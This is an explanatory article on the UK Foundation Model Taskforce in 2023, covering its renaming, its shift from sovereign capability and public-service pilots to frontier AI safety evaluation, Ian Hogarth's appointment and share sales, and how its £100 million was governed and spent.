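# The UK Foundation Model Taskforce, later the Frontier AI Taskforce, in 2023

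## Background: British AI policy in spring 2023 and the terms used here

The Foundation Model Taskforce was a team inside the British government that examined the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the dangers they might pose. Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for it in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and in November turned it into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. Officials mostly called it "the Taskforce" under both earlier names. The terms "foundation model" and "frontier AI" come from the jargon of AI research.

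### Foundation models and ChatGPT

A foundation model can do many different tasks, at least passably, because its developer trains it on a very large and mixed body of data and only afterwards adapts it to particular tasks. For most of its history, AI software did one job at a time, such as playing chess. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the press release that announced the money, says the training data may be text, images, video or audio. It gives ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples, though strictly speaking those are products, and the foundation model is the large language model (a model that works on text) underneath. By June, in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government referred more precisely to the models that power such services.

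*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper from October 2023, describes how companies make a language model. During pre-training, the model works through millions or billions of documents, predicting each next word. Its predictions are random at first, but the training process corrects its errors until it is much better than people at predicting the next word of a randomly chosen document. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on carefully chosen examples, so that it handles a special task or behaves as they want. Pre-training uses the vast majority of the computing power and produces most of the model's abilities. In 2023, developing one of the most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds, so only a few organisations made them, while many more firms built products using them.

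OpenAI, an American company, released ChatGPT in November 2022. Language models had existed for years, but most people had never used one. ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser ask one to draft a letter or fix code. In December the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised ministers, wrote a memo urging rapid work on national capability in foundation models, as the council recalled in *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023).

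The UK government first promised a taskforce in March 2023, giving ChatGPT and Bard as the reason. At that point it emphasised opportunity, saying that the technology had "powerful potential" and that Britain should be at the forefront of it. By November, Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, was calling the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Sputnik was the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 surprised the United States.

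GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, did worse than most people on calculus questions, while GPT-4, which OpenAI released only months later, scored around the human median. The UK government acknowledged in its discussion paper that nobody could reliably forecast which new abilities a larger model would have, and that users kept finding abilities that tests before release had missed. Most testing of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, and outsiders had no way to check the results. Ministers who wanted to know what the next year's models might do therefore had to rely largely on the companies that would be selling them.

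### The new ministry and its White Paper

In spring 2023, AI policy belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created on 7 February in a reshuffle that produced four new departments. The department's task was to turn scientific and technical advances into better public services, new jobs and economic growth, according to the UK government's *PM: Making government deliver for the British people* (2023). It took in the Government Office for Science and parts of two older ministries, one for business and energy and the other for digital policy and culture.

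Donelan led DSIT from the start, apart from a maternity leave. Chloe Smith stood in for her from 28 April to 20 July, as the UK government's *Chloe Smith* biography confirms. So Donelan spoke for the ministry when it announced the Taskforce's funding in April, and Smith when it announced the chair in June.

On 29 March, between the first mention of the Taskforce and the announcement of its funding, Donelan presented a White Paper to Parliament. British governments use White Papers to set out policy before they legislate. This one, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), proposed five principles for AI in every sector, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. Existing regulators would apply them, each in its own field. The ministry planned no new AI regulator and,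 at first, no new law, because it feared that rigid rules would hold back innovation. It expected that it would later give regulators a legal duty to take account of the principles, unless the voluntary approach worked well enough.

DSIT recognised that foundation models fitted this scheme badly. A medicines regulator can judge an AI tool that reads scans, and a financial regulator can judge one that scores loan applications, but a general-purpose language model might be used in search engines, medical devices and legal services at once. It was therefore unlikely to fall squarely within any single regulator's remit, and a defect in it could spread quickly to every product that firms had adapted from it. DSIT nonetheless thought it "premature" to regulate such models specifically. It promised to monitor them, raised the possibility of requiring developers to report models above a certain size,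 and presented the Taskforce as the way to build British capability. Under the White Paper, no regulator had the specific job of examining the models themselves, a gap that the Taskforce's safety work went on to address.

### Frontier AI, evaluation, red-teaming and state capacity

By the autumn, the government had defined "frontier AI", the term in the Taskforce's second name, as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. It used the same wording in its discussion paper and in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). GPT-4 is the obvious example for that year. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was also very advanced, but it does only one thing, and the discussion paper left it out. Because the definition refers to the best models of the moment, a model drops out of the category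 when better ones overtake it, though it remains a foundation model. On 2 November the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded that people disputed the term, and gave the new Institute a remit that also covered narrow systems with a high potential for harm.

DSIT uses "evaluation" to mean a systematic assessment of the properties of an AI system that are relevant to safety. The simplest kind resembles a school exam. In an account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described putting 101 microbiology questions to language models dating from 2021 to 2023. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over those two years. This is good evidence of how fast the models were improving at answering questions in one subject, but poor evidence of whether someone with bad intentions could do more damage with a model than with a search engine. To find that out, researchers have to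 compare what people manage with each. Officials also insisted that an evaluation was not a pass-or-fail test. The Institute would not certify any system as safe, and the decision to release a model stayed with the company.

Red-teaming is testing in which people try to get past a model's safeguards or draw something harmful out of it. In 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, red-teamed chatbots in what the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023) called the largest public event of its kind for generative AI. Rumman Chowdhury, who helped run it, went on to work with the Taskforce. The Institute later counted red-teaming as one form of evaluation, and used scores from question sets to decide what its experts should investigate further. The *Issue Brief* on red-teaming from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes a cycle: testers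 find a weakness, developers add a safeguard, and testing starts again. One successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but a failed attack shows much less, since the next tester may think of something new.

Political scientists use "state capacity" to mean a government's ability to do what it sets out to do, such as collecting taxes. The Taskforce used this older term more narrowly, for the ability to examine advanced AI with the government's own staff and equipment. Its favourite example was DSIT, which employed roughly 1,500 civil servants. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its first progress report that when its chair arrived in June 2023, only one of them was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. Equipment mattered too, because some safety experiments need far more computing power than universities and ministries usually had.

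### A unit, a regulator and a statutory agency

A regulator has legal powers over firms. For example, the Competition and Markets Authority, which Parliament created by statute, can fine companies and block mergers. It published an initial review of foundation models in September 2023. Parliament can also create an agency by statute without making it a regulator. It passed an Act in 2022 to create the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research. The Act sets the agency's purpose, so a minister cannot change that purpose or close the agency simply by announcing it.

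The Taskforce was a unit of DSIT, so its staff and money were the ministry's and it had no separate legal existence. Ministers could create it, rename it and change its task without legislation, and they did all three within eight months. This arrangement let them act quickly, but the Taskforce could not order a company to hand over a model or to delay a release, and it could test only what companies agreed to let it test.

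The AI Safety Institute called itself an independent evaluator while stating that it was part of DSIT. Both descriptions are fair if "independent" means independent of the companies, but the institute was not independent of ministers, and DSIT also had the job of helping the British AI industry to grow. DSIT was aware of the general problem and undertook to consider whether an independent body would eventually do better than a government unit at the central tasks in its White Paper, such as tracking AI risks across the economy.

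The Taskforce was not responsible for those central tasks. Donelan told Parliament in *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that by September DSIT had set up a separate central AI risk function to identify and monitor risks, with the Taskforce as one of several sources of expertise. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to the chair of a House of Lords committee, she wrote that the Institute the Taskforce became was "not a regulator itself" and would not determine government regulation.

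### Main dates in 2023

- March: the government first mentions the Taskforce, in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and security strategy.
- 24 April: Sunak and Donelan announce £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce.
- 18 June: the government names Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair.
- 7 September: the Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce and publishes its first progress report.
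- 30 October: the Taskforce publishes its second progress report.
- 2 November: the Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute, on the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

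## What the Taskforce was for: sovereign capability, public services and safety

The government first described the Taskforce in its Integrated Review Refresh of March 2023 (copy held by the University of Surrey, 2024). The passage, which does not mention safety, comes in a chapter on how Britain could gain an advantage over its rivals. Ministers named AI as one of five priority technologies, along with semiconductors, quantum technologies, telecommunications and engineering biology. They wanted a taskforce to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models" and advise them directly. One of its first jobs would be to define its mission and propose investments.

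On 24 April the UK government said the Taskforce would invest its £100 million in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", which would create openings for British firms. The first pilots in public services were due within six months. Officials hoped that AI would speed up diagnoses and drug discovery, and relieve teachers of some of their routine work. They also cited economic forecasts, including one that wide adoption of foundation models could triple the growth rate of national productivity.

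In the April announcement, the government treated safety as a condition for all this. Donelan called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, because the public and businesses would adopt AI confidently only if they trusted it. She promised that the Taskforce would give this priority. On this argument, making AI more reliable would also help sell it, since a hospital will not use software that invents test results. The government did not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons. The only person to mention "risks" in the press release was Marc Warner, the head of the British AI company Faculty, whom officials had invited to comment.

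Paul Scully, a junior minister, said in a written answer on 24 May that the Taskforce would develop several specific uses of the technology, probably in public services such as healthcare and in national security. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces the answer from the parliamentary record.

### Four meanings of sovereign capability

Sovereign capability is a country's ability to build, run or secure a technology without depending on foreign suppliers. The government did not say what this would involve for foundation models. It could mean at least four things, which would cost vastly different amounts.

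Taken most literally, "sovereign capability" meant that Britain would train a national model. Abu Dhabi had done roughly that. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company based in Britain, told peers in September 2023 that Abu Dhabi's government had funded the most powerful open language model then available, released the week before. He said in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) that it rivalled GPT-3.5, and that the more capable GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to develop.

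Some readers thought Britain was about to try the same. The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) reported that the Taskforce would develop foundation models. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023) went further, describing models meant to rival ChatGPT. In the April text, the government promised only to develop the "safe and reliable use" of foundation models, which is compatible with using somebody else's. Scully came closer in May when he said the money would "support the development of models", but that could also describe a grant to a private company.

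A second meaning is owning the computing power. With a large enough computer in Britain, researchers can train or test models without renting machines from an American cloud company. The April text supports this meaning well. Infrastructure was one of the two stated uses of the £100 million, and the Taskforce was also to help steer a separate sum of around £900 million, which the Budget had set aside for a very large "exascale" supercomputer and a computing facility for AI research. Even so, the independence would have been partial, because many of the computers' most important parts would not have been British. When a peer asked in November about making processors in Britain, the minister for AI replied that a semiconductor foundry would cost "multiple tens of billions of pounds" and might well fail.

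Sovereign capability can also mean buying well. A government that understands what it is buying can decide where its data is held, make sure that it can change supplier, and help a young British company grow by placing early orders. The AI Council recommended this in the same month, urging "smart procurement" and suggesting that the public sector should be an early customer for the technology. Procurement was the other stated use of the £100 million, so the text supports this meaning at least as firmly as computing power. However, this meaning fits the word "sovereign" least well, since a health service that signs a good contract with an American supplier still depends on that supplier.

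Finally, a country might want its own experts, who can tell ministers what a model does regardless of who made it. In April the government said an "expert taskforce" would bring together people from government and industry, but it announced no plan to hire AI researchers. The AI Council was more specific. It listed seven functions that a "national capability" in foundation models should serve, and put rigorous testing of what the models can and cannot do at the top. By that definition, a team of civil servants who test American models adds to British capability even if it never builds a model. The Taskforce eventually became very like such a team, though the April announcement gave little sign of this.

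The government's general policy on technology may explain why it left the matter so open. Since 2021 its formula had been "own, collaborate, access", under which Britain would build some technologies at home, develop others with allies and obtain the rest from abroad. For each of the five priority technologies, the Refresh promised "a clear route to assured access". Assured access is a much looser aim than ownership, and all four meanings satisfy it.

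### A British language model as a test case

On 28 November 2023, Baroness Stowell, who chaired the House of Lords committee studying large language models, asked what the government thought of developing a sovereign large language model. She acknowledged that building one from scratch would be expensive and mentioned a cheaper option. The government could commission an established developer to build a model for it, using public sector data that could stay under government control.

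Viscount Camrose, the Minister for AI and Intellectual Property, replied that the government saw the advantages "in principle" but would wait for evidence. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day records his answers. He pointed to the £900 million for computing and a further half a billion pounds that the Chancellor had announced the week before, and argued that this spending would let Britain acquire a model later if it chose to, which he called "retaining optionality". He thought new chips would produce a more interesting range of models over the following year, and that the government could reconsider then.

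Camrose also said that the government would base its decision on what the new models could do, which sectors they could help, and whether there were uses that suppliers elsewhere did not offer "on favourable commercial terms". These are a buyer's criteria. A government seeking independence would want a national model even if a foreign company offered a good price, because the company might later raise the price or withdraw the product. Seven months after promising sovereign capability, the government was paying for computers and had postponed the decision about a model.

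The House of Lords report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) compared three ways of getting a model for government use. Buying one off the shelf would be quick and cheap, but the government would have little control over its safeguards or over what happened to private data. Developing one from scratch would give the most control but would require a kind of high-risk research that governments tend to do badly. The committee preferred a middle course much like Stowell's suggestion, in which an outside developer would train the model to the government's standards and license it to run on secure government computers. Departments could then adapt smaller versions for their own work.

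Epoch, a research group, told the committee that building and maintaining the infrastructure for a large language model would cost $300–600 million, while renting enough computing power to train one might cost $40–100 million. The Taskforce's £100 million was worth about $125 million in April 2023. That could have paid for one training run on rented machines and some salaries, but it was less than half the lower estimate for infrastructure. The budget therefore gave reason to doubt that the April announcement was a plan to build a lasting rival to ChatGPT.

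There was also a respectable case against building a sovereign model. Fallon's *Public sector use of AI* quotes a report that expressed doubt that a public competitor to GPT-4 would produce enough value to justify its cost. The report advised public bodies to be "fast followers", which adopt a technology once other people have tried it out. The best argument for a sovereign model concerns data. The NHS provides most of the healthcare that 98% of the population receives, so its records are unusually complete, and a government might reasonably hesitate to hand them to a foreign company. A peer made this argument a year after Camrose's appearance, in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (2024), and called for a sovereign AI capability trained on linked NHS data, which Britain evidently still lacked.

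### Safety research moves to the front

In June, the emphasis shifted towards safety. Sunak announced on 7 June that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. When the UK government named Ian Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce on 18 June, it said that safety research before the summit would be "a key focus" in the coming months. The Taskforce would study the risks of AI and contribute to work on international "guardrails", such as shared safety standards. Chloe Smith, standing in for Donelan, still spoke of using the technology to deliver growth, and officials still expected the Taskforce to help build British capabilities in foundation models. But the announcement no longer included the word "sovereign", the procurement or the pilots.

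Hogarth was blunter in a public call for staff on Twitter, telling AI specialists and safety researchers that "we have £100m to spend on AI safety". Ministers had promised the same money to infrastructure and public services eight weeks earlier. His message does not show how DSIT controlled or spent the money, but people who applied for jobs that summer had good reason to think they were joining a safety organisation.

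On 7 September the Taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth wrote in its first progress report that the Prime Minister had given it the mission of building a research team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI", and the Taskforce gave those risks as the reason for its new name. An AI system that writes software nearly as well as a person might help criminals attack computer networks, and one that is good at modelling biology might help somebody make a weapon. Hogarth wanted a neutral third party to develop the tests for such abilities, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". He did not report any work on public services. The closest thing was the appointment of Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor, to the advisory board, partly so that somebody could speak about uses of AI in places like doctors' surgeries.

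Unlike the neutral technical term "foundation model", "frontier AI", as officials used it that day, included possible danger in its definition. UKTN (2023), a technology news site, reported the definition as highly capable foundation models with possible dangerous capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". The government's October definition left danger out and is easier to apply, since nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous before deciding to examine it.

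Five days after the renaming, Baroness Harding asked Hogarth about the Taskforce's objectives. "The core objective is state capacity", he told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. He argued that when British politicians were deciding what to allow in fertility treatment and embryo research, the country had plenty of publicly funded scientists who understood the subject. In AI, he said, many of the best academics had left for private companies, and the government now needed its own researchers. His instructions, as he recalled them, were to quickly build a research team that could help ministers understand guardrails. He did not rule out work on AI's benefits, but he thought the national security problems were urgent and had to come first.

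### Whether the pilots happened

The six months ended in late October. On the 30th, in the published summary of his second progress report, Hogarth (2023) listed the growth of the research team, new partner organisations, help with the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, and research for the summit, but no public service pilots.

Members of Parliament were asking about public sector AI at the time, though not specifically about the Taskforce's promise. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also includes Scully's answer of 13 November to a question about what DSIT was doing to find new uses for AI. The answer would have been a natural place to announce the pilots, but Scully instead mentioned £100 million for AI in the life sciences, up to £2 million for an online school to improve AI tools for teachers, a health ministry project that looked for signs of mental distress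 in public social media posts, and a virtual recruiter for the Royal Navy. He credited none of these to the Taskforce.

In a follow-up question, DSIT was asked for a table of all the new uses it had identified. Its answer of 21 November, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was that each public body looked for its own uses and DSIT did not "identify and track" them. The ministry added that it had not itself adopted any AI tools and was "in the pilot stage". This does little to show that the promise was kept, because the answer concerned DSIT's own efficiency, and a pilot inside the ministry would be a poor substitute for one in a hospital or a school. A week later Camrose told the Lords that departments were each working out their own approaches, and that he expected no AI models serving several departments until some time in 2024.

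Other parts of the public sector were experimenting with AI. Tech Monitor noted that October that the Department for Education had apparently run a trial in which chatbots analysed long reports, a job normally done by civil servants. In March 2024 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported that 70% of the government bodies it had surveyed were piloting AI or planning to. Pilots were fairly common, and it is hard to see why ministers would have kept quiet about one that the Taskforce had launched on time, so it most probably launched none. Ministers did not publicly cancel the promise, but they seem to have stopped mentioning it.

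### Whether the purpose changed

*National Institutions for AI Safety*, a November 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, said that the Taskforce's name had kept changing but that its purpose had "always been the same: to evaluate, discuss, and mitigate AI risks". The Center, an American non-profit, had become one of the Taskforce's partners in September. The events described above could easily suggest instead that the government founded the Taskforce to spread AI and then changed its purpose.

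The newsletter's account has some basis, because Donelan did promise in April that the Taskforce would prioritise safety. She was still arguing for safety on 2 November, when she wrote that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption". But the newsletter credited the Taskforce in April with a job it did not yet have. The April announcement contains no plan to evaluate models for dangerous abilities. Donelan then used "safety" mainly to mean that a product worked reliably enough for people to trust it. By September, Hogarth was worried that highly effective products might help people with harmful aims.

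In a ministerial statement on 19 September, twelve days after the renaming, Donelan told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged the Taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier. She also said that its researchers and civil servants would develop safety research, "strengthen UK AI capability and deliver public sector use cases", and she described the original £100 million as money to help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI". The Taskforce therefore still had three jobs, two of which dated from the spring. This counts against the view that ministers had formally replaced one purpose with another. It counts at least as heavily against the newsletter, since two of the three jobs were not about risk.

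The rest of her statement gives a better idea of the Taskforce's daily work. The progress she reported was on the advisory board, the research team and its partnerships with AI companies and non-profits, nearly all of which served the safety work. By the end of October, the Taskforce had at least the Bristol supercomputer to show for its work on sovereign capability, but no one had reported any progress on public services. Its stated purpose had barely changed since April, but it had spent the summer on safety.

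When Stowell pressed him in November, Camrose agreed that the emphasis had moved towards safety. He insisted, though, that safety and innovation were not alternatives, and regretted that the government's language so often favoured one or the other. The committee concluded that government attention was shifting "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety".

Ministers did not formally narrow the remit until 2 November, when they created the AI Safety Institute. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the Institute would continue the safety research, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept the work on public sector uses and British capability. In its policy paper on the Institute, DSIT still called the work on public sector uses and capability core parts of the Taskforce's mission, and described the Taskforce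 as "the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI".

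## How the Taskforce was set up: its chair, authority, money and accountability

### The Vaccine Taskforce

From the first funding announcement in April 2023, ministers said they were modelling the new body on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which the government had created in April 2020 to secure vaccines for the United Kingdom. The Vaccine Taskforce worked at first on behalf of the business ministry, according to the National Audit Office. Its chair in 2020 was Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in new medicines.

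In her statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Bingham described her job as setting the strategy, building the team and empowering it to deliver the Prime Minister's priorities. The team could strike deals directly with vaccine companies, acting through the civil service, but it did not approve its own spending. A committee of ministers took the large decisions and officials took the smaller ones. The Business Secretary answered to Parliament for the work and the money.

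Diplomat Magazine's *Westminster Reflections* lists the committee's members as the Business Secretary, the Health Secretary, the Chief Secretary to the Treasury and a Cabinet Office minister. A ministry that wants to spend a very large sum usually has to persuade the Treasury separately, but here a Treasury minister took part in the decision, which saved a round of negotiation. Bingham's team still had to submit business cases in the standard Whitehall format, which she thought demanded far too much detail. Government auditors arrived in July 2020, before any vaccine was available, and she found their enquiries time-consuming too.

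The UK Vaccine Taskforce (2020) attributed much of its success to this approval process and to a ring-fenced budget (money set aside for its work alone). It said it was "inconceivable" that the team could have secured the vaccines it wanted without them. The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) reported that 85% of adults in England had received two doses by the end of October 2021, against a planning assumption of 75%. *NAO lauds vaccine rollout but flags staff-fatigue concerns* (Markson, 2022) reported that the auditors considered the £8.3 billion programme good value for money. Paul Goodman wrote, in his introduction to the text of Bingham's lecture *From Wartime to Peacetime*, that many people would name the vaccine taskforce as the government's biggest success.

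These figures describe the whole vaccination programme, so the NHS, which gave the injections, deserves part of the credit. The scientists also deserve much of the credit, because a taskforce with the same powers would have achieved little if the clinical trials had failed.

### How far the comparison holds

In June, the UK government promised the taskforce "the same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, so that its chair and team could make decisions quickly. This was the closest ministers came to a full argument for copying the earlier taskforce. Their reasoning seems to have been that AI was urgent, that someone from outside government should lead the work with the Prime Minister's direct support, and that the usual approvals would take too long.

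The urgency of AI rested on forecasts, whereas in 2020 officials could count the people dying each week without a vaccine. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told peers in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) hearings that Britain had twelve years to think between the first IVF treatment in 1978 and the Act that regulated it. She did not believe it would have as long with AI. Donelan similarly told MPs that December, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), that she expected the next set of models within six months, whereas a new law takes about a year.

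This is a good argument for acting before Parliament can legislate, but a weaker one for reusing the emergency arrangements of 2020, because nobody could say how much harm a month's delay would do. Sunak himself had chosen the Taskforce's tightest deadline, the November summit.

The comparison works better for leadership. Innes, who had worked in a government department, told peers that most of the leading research was happening in companies, and that officials found it hard to recruit people who understood it. Hogarth, like Bingham, was an investor who already knew the industry. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and former AI Council member, had been working with government for seven years and said he felt "a little annoyed" by the suggestion that it had no experts to call on. He was right that ministers had access to good advice, but the Taskforce wanted people who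 would be there every day to test models, which academic advisers are not.

Lawrence did agree that support from the top mattered. He had worked on machine learning in Amazon's supply chain, and found that such projects needed senior executives who understood them. A colleague at another company had focused on the chief financial officer, who then started approving money for projects across the business. A Prime Minister can do much the same for a small team in a new ministry. This risks making the team dependent on one politician's enthusiasm, though Hogarth was still chair after Sunak left office in July 2024.

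The case for delegated authority is weaker, because the Taskforce had fewer large decisions to make. Bingham's team needed ministers to commit very large sums to vaccines that might not work. Hogarth's team mainly hired researchers and arranged work with outside organisations, so slow recruitment was a bigger threat to it than a slow ministerial committee.

The comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce is weakest on what each body was trying to obtain. The Vaccine Taskforce was buying a product from companies that wanted to sell it, and a medicines regulator would decide whether the product was safe. The AI Taskforce was trying to examine models that companies were already selling to others. Camrose said in September, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that it was "not competing with the labs" in building such models. A company that let the government test its model could hope for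 goodwill, but not for an order worth hundreds of millions of pounds. The comparison suited the April plan better because that plan was partly about procurement.

The AI work also had no obvious end point, because new models would keep arriving and each would need testing. When Stowell asked at the September hearing what the public would get for its money, Hogarth said he would feel he had done a good job if the average British person felt safer and saw some tangible benefit in daily life. Those are reasonable hopes, but it would be difficult to tell whether the Taskforce had fulfilled them, whereas officials could count vaccine doses and compare them with a target.

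### Ian Hogarth's appointment

In April the UK government promised to name a chair that summer. Matt Clifford, chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, advised Sunak and Donelan on setting up the Taskforce until Hogarth was appointed in June.

Hogarth had founded the concert-listings start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural. Since 2018 he had co-written the annual *State of AI* report, and he was a visiting professor at University College London. He took the post without pay and kept his existing job.

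He was also known for his essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, which the *Financial Times* published in April 2023, shortly before ministers announced the £100 million. "God-like AI" was his name for a superhuman form of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical technology that many of the leading AI companies were trying to build. He feared that it could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. According to a summary by Longreads (2023), he wanted companies to collaborate instead of racing, to spend more on alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and to be open to some government oversight. He ended the essay by writing about his sister Rosemary, a doctor who died of a brain tumour in 2015. His family had hoped for a new treatment in time, so he understood why people put their faith in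 a superhuman intelligence that might find one.

In September Hogarth still described a race between countries as well as companies. He told the Lords that investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had grown from $20 million to $20 billion in a decade. Sunak had chosen a chair who thought the industry was moving too fast, but Hogarth also told the hearing that he was very excited about how machine learning could improve everyday life.

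Hogarth reported directly to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, as ministers had promised in April. Only the Technology Secretary's department was accountable to Parliament for what he did.

### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth owned shares in several of the companies whose work the Taskforce would examine. In June the government said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them. It did not name the companies.

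The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) does name them. Four were directly within the Taskforce's scope:

- Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models
- Stability AI, a British developer best known for image generation
- Conjecture, a London company working on AI safety
- Lakera, which makes security tools for AI systems

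He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in the AI company Faculty, although DSIT considered it out of scope. He kept his Stability AI shares but arranged not to profit personally from them. The Anthropic shares were the most awkward, because the company was one of three that had promised the Taskforce access to their models.

DSIT also fixed the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023, when Hogarth became chair, regardless of their value when he sold them. This prevented him from profiting from any rise before he sold, including one that his own decisions had helped to cause. The sales were still unfinished in September, and Hogarth gave that as a reason for not yet publishing the details.

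Hogarth agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass on confidential information he learned as chair. He continued to work at Plural, but agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the Taskforce's scope. The terms did not stop Plural from investing in such companies. When Stowell asked in September about his conflicts of interest, and especially about the business that was still investing in start-ups, he talked only about his own shares. He said he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, DSIT's Permanent Secretary, and they had both tried to be "whiter than white". Stowell suggested publishing the arrangements, and Hogarth agreed. At the end of November she was still in touch with Munby about this.

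Bingham had gone through something similar in 2020, when a health ministry official examined her activities in companies and the Cabinet Office signed off the result before her appointment became final. Such conflicts are hard to avoid when a government wants a chair who knows an industry from the inside. Clifford later ran into the same difficulty, and resigned as chair of the research agency in September 2026 after an MP raised concerns about his new job at Anthropic (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026).

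Selling shares removes a financial interest, but someone who has spent years among AI founders may still see things as they do. In November, Stowell asked Camrose how he would avoid regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials meant to oversee it. Camrose talked about helping smaller companies compete with established ones. That might limit the power of the largest firms, but it would do little to reduce officials' reliance on the industry for their knowledge.

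### Treasury controls and the role of Ollie Ilott

In British government, the Treasury lets each ministry spend up to certain limits without asking, and the ministry passes some of that authority down to its officials. In its first progress report, in September, the Frontier AI Taskforce described itself as a start-up that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government", although the June announcement could easily suggest that Hogarth would have unusual freedom to spend.

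Under those rules, Munby was the Accounting Officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for how a ministry spends public money. DSIT would include the Taskforce's spending in its ordinary annual accounts, and the Treasury would apply the same controls to it as to the ministry's other spending. DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest covered everyone the Taskforce appointed, and the standard restrictions on outside jobs would apply when they left.

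This isn't enough to show that the government broke its promise, because the Vaccine Taskforce had also belonged to a ministry and written standard business cases, and a minister had answered to Parliament for it. Its special advantages were a ring-fenced budget and a committee of four ministers. The AI Taskforce had a sum of money assigned to it, which is at least similar to a ring-fenced budget. But the government described no equivalent committee in its April and June announcements or in the September report, and "the same" Treasury controls would leave little room for one. If "delegated authority" meant what Bingham's Vaccine Taskforce had, the AI Taskforce probably did not receive it.

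It still moved quickly, most likely because it had political support. The clearest sign of that support was the appointment of Ollie Ilott as director, announced in September. Ilott, a civil servant, had been running the Prime Minister's domestic private office, which manages the flow of decisions to and from the Prime Minister. Before that he had led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic, and teams working on the Brexit negotiations and legislation. Hogarth thanked Sunak for releasing him to the Taskforce.

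Hogarth was part-time and new to government, so he needed someone who knew how to get decisions made in Whitehall. Ilott led the civil servants, who worked alongside the technical researchers. Hogarth praised Ilott's "General Groves" energy, after Leslie Groves, the American army officer who ran the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. Like Groves, Ilott was an administrator whose job was roughly to organise the work of scientists.

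### The £100 million

In April the government described the £100 million as "initial start-up funding" but did not say over what period it would be spent. Lawrence told the Lords in September that the money was for five years, or an average of £20 million a year, but on 28 November Baroness Harding thought the budget was £100 million a year. Camrose, giving evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee, told her it was about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in all. He was describing the new AI Safety Institute's funding rather than the original £100 million.

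Harding had also asked Hogarth in September how he meant to spend the money, and he replied that it would go mainly on recruiting expert researchers. She observed that £100 million "does buy you quite a lot of them", and he said that he had ten so far. Stowell pressed him, assuming that it could not all be going on salaries. Hogarth said he was describing only the spending to date, and gave no breakdown of the rest. According to a written answer from that autumn, also on Parallel Parliament, the Taskforce had 14 researchers. Even at £200,000 each a year, which is probably generous for the civil service, their pay would have come to £2.8 million a year.

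In November Harding asked how much the body had spent so far that year. Camrose did not give a figure, but said the money went mainly on people, including outside experts, and also on computing power and a highly secure place to work. He offered to send more detail in writing, and Harding asked for the split between people and equipment. The committee published his follow-up letter, *Letter to the Chair from Viscount Camrose* (2024), in January.

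The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) spent £13.1 billion in the financial year ending March 2024, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024). The summary of expenditure has separate figures for DSIT's agencies, but the Taskforce was part of the core department, whose spending appears under broad headings such as "Science and Research". The summary therefore doesn't show how much of its £100 million the Taskforce had spent.

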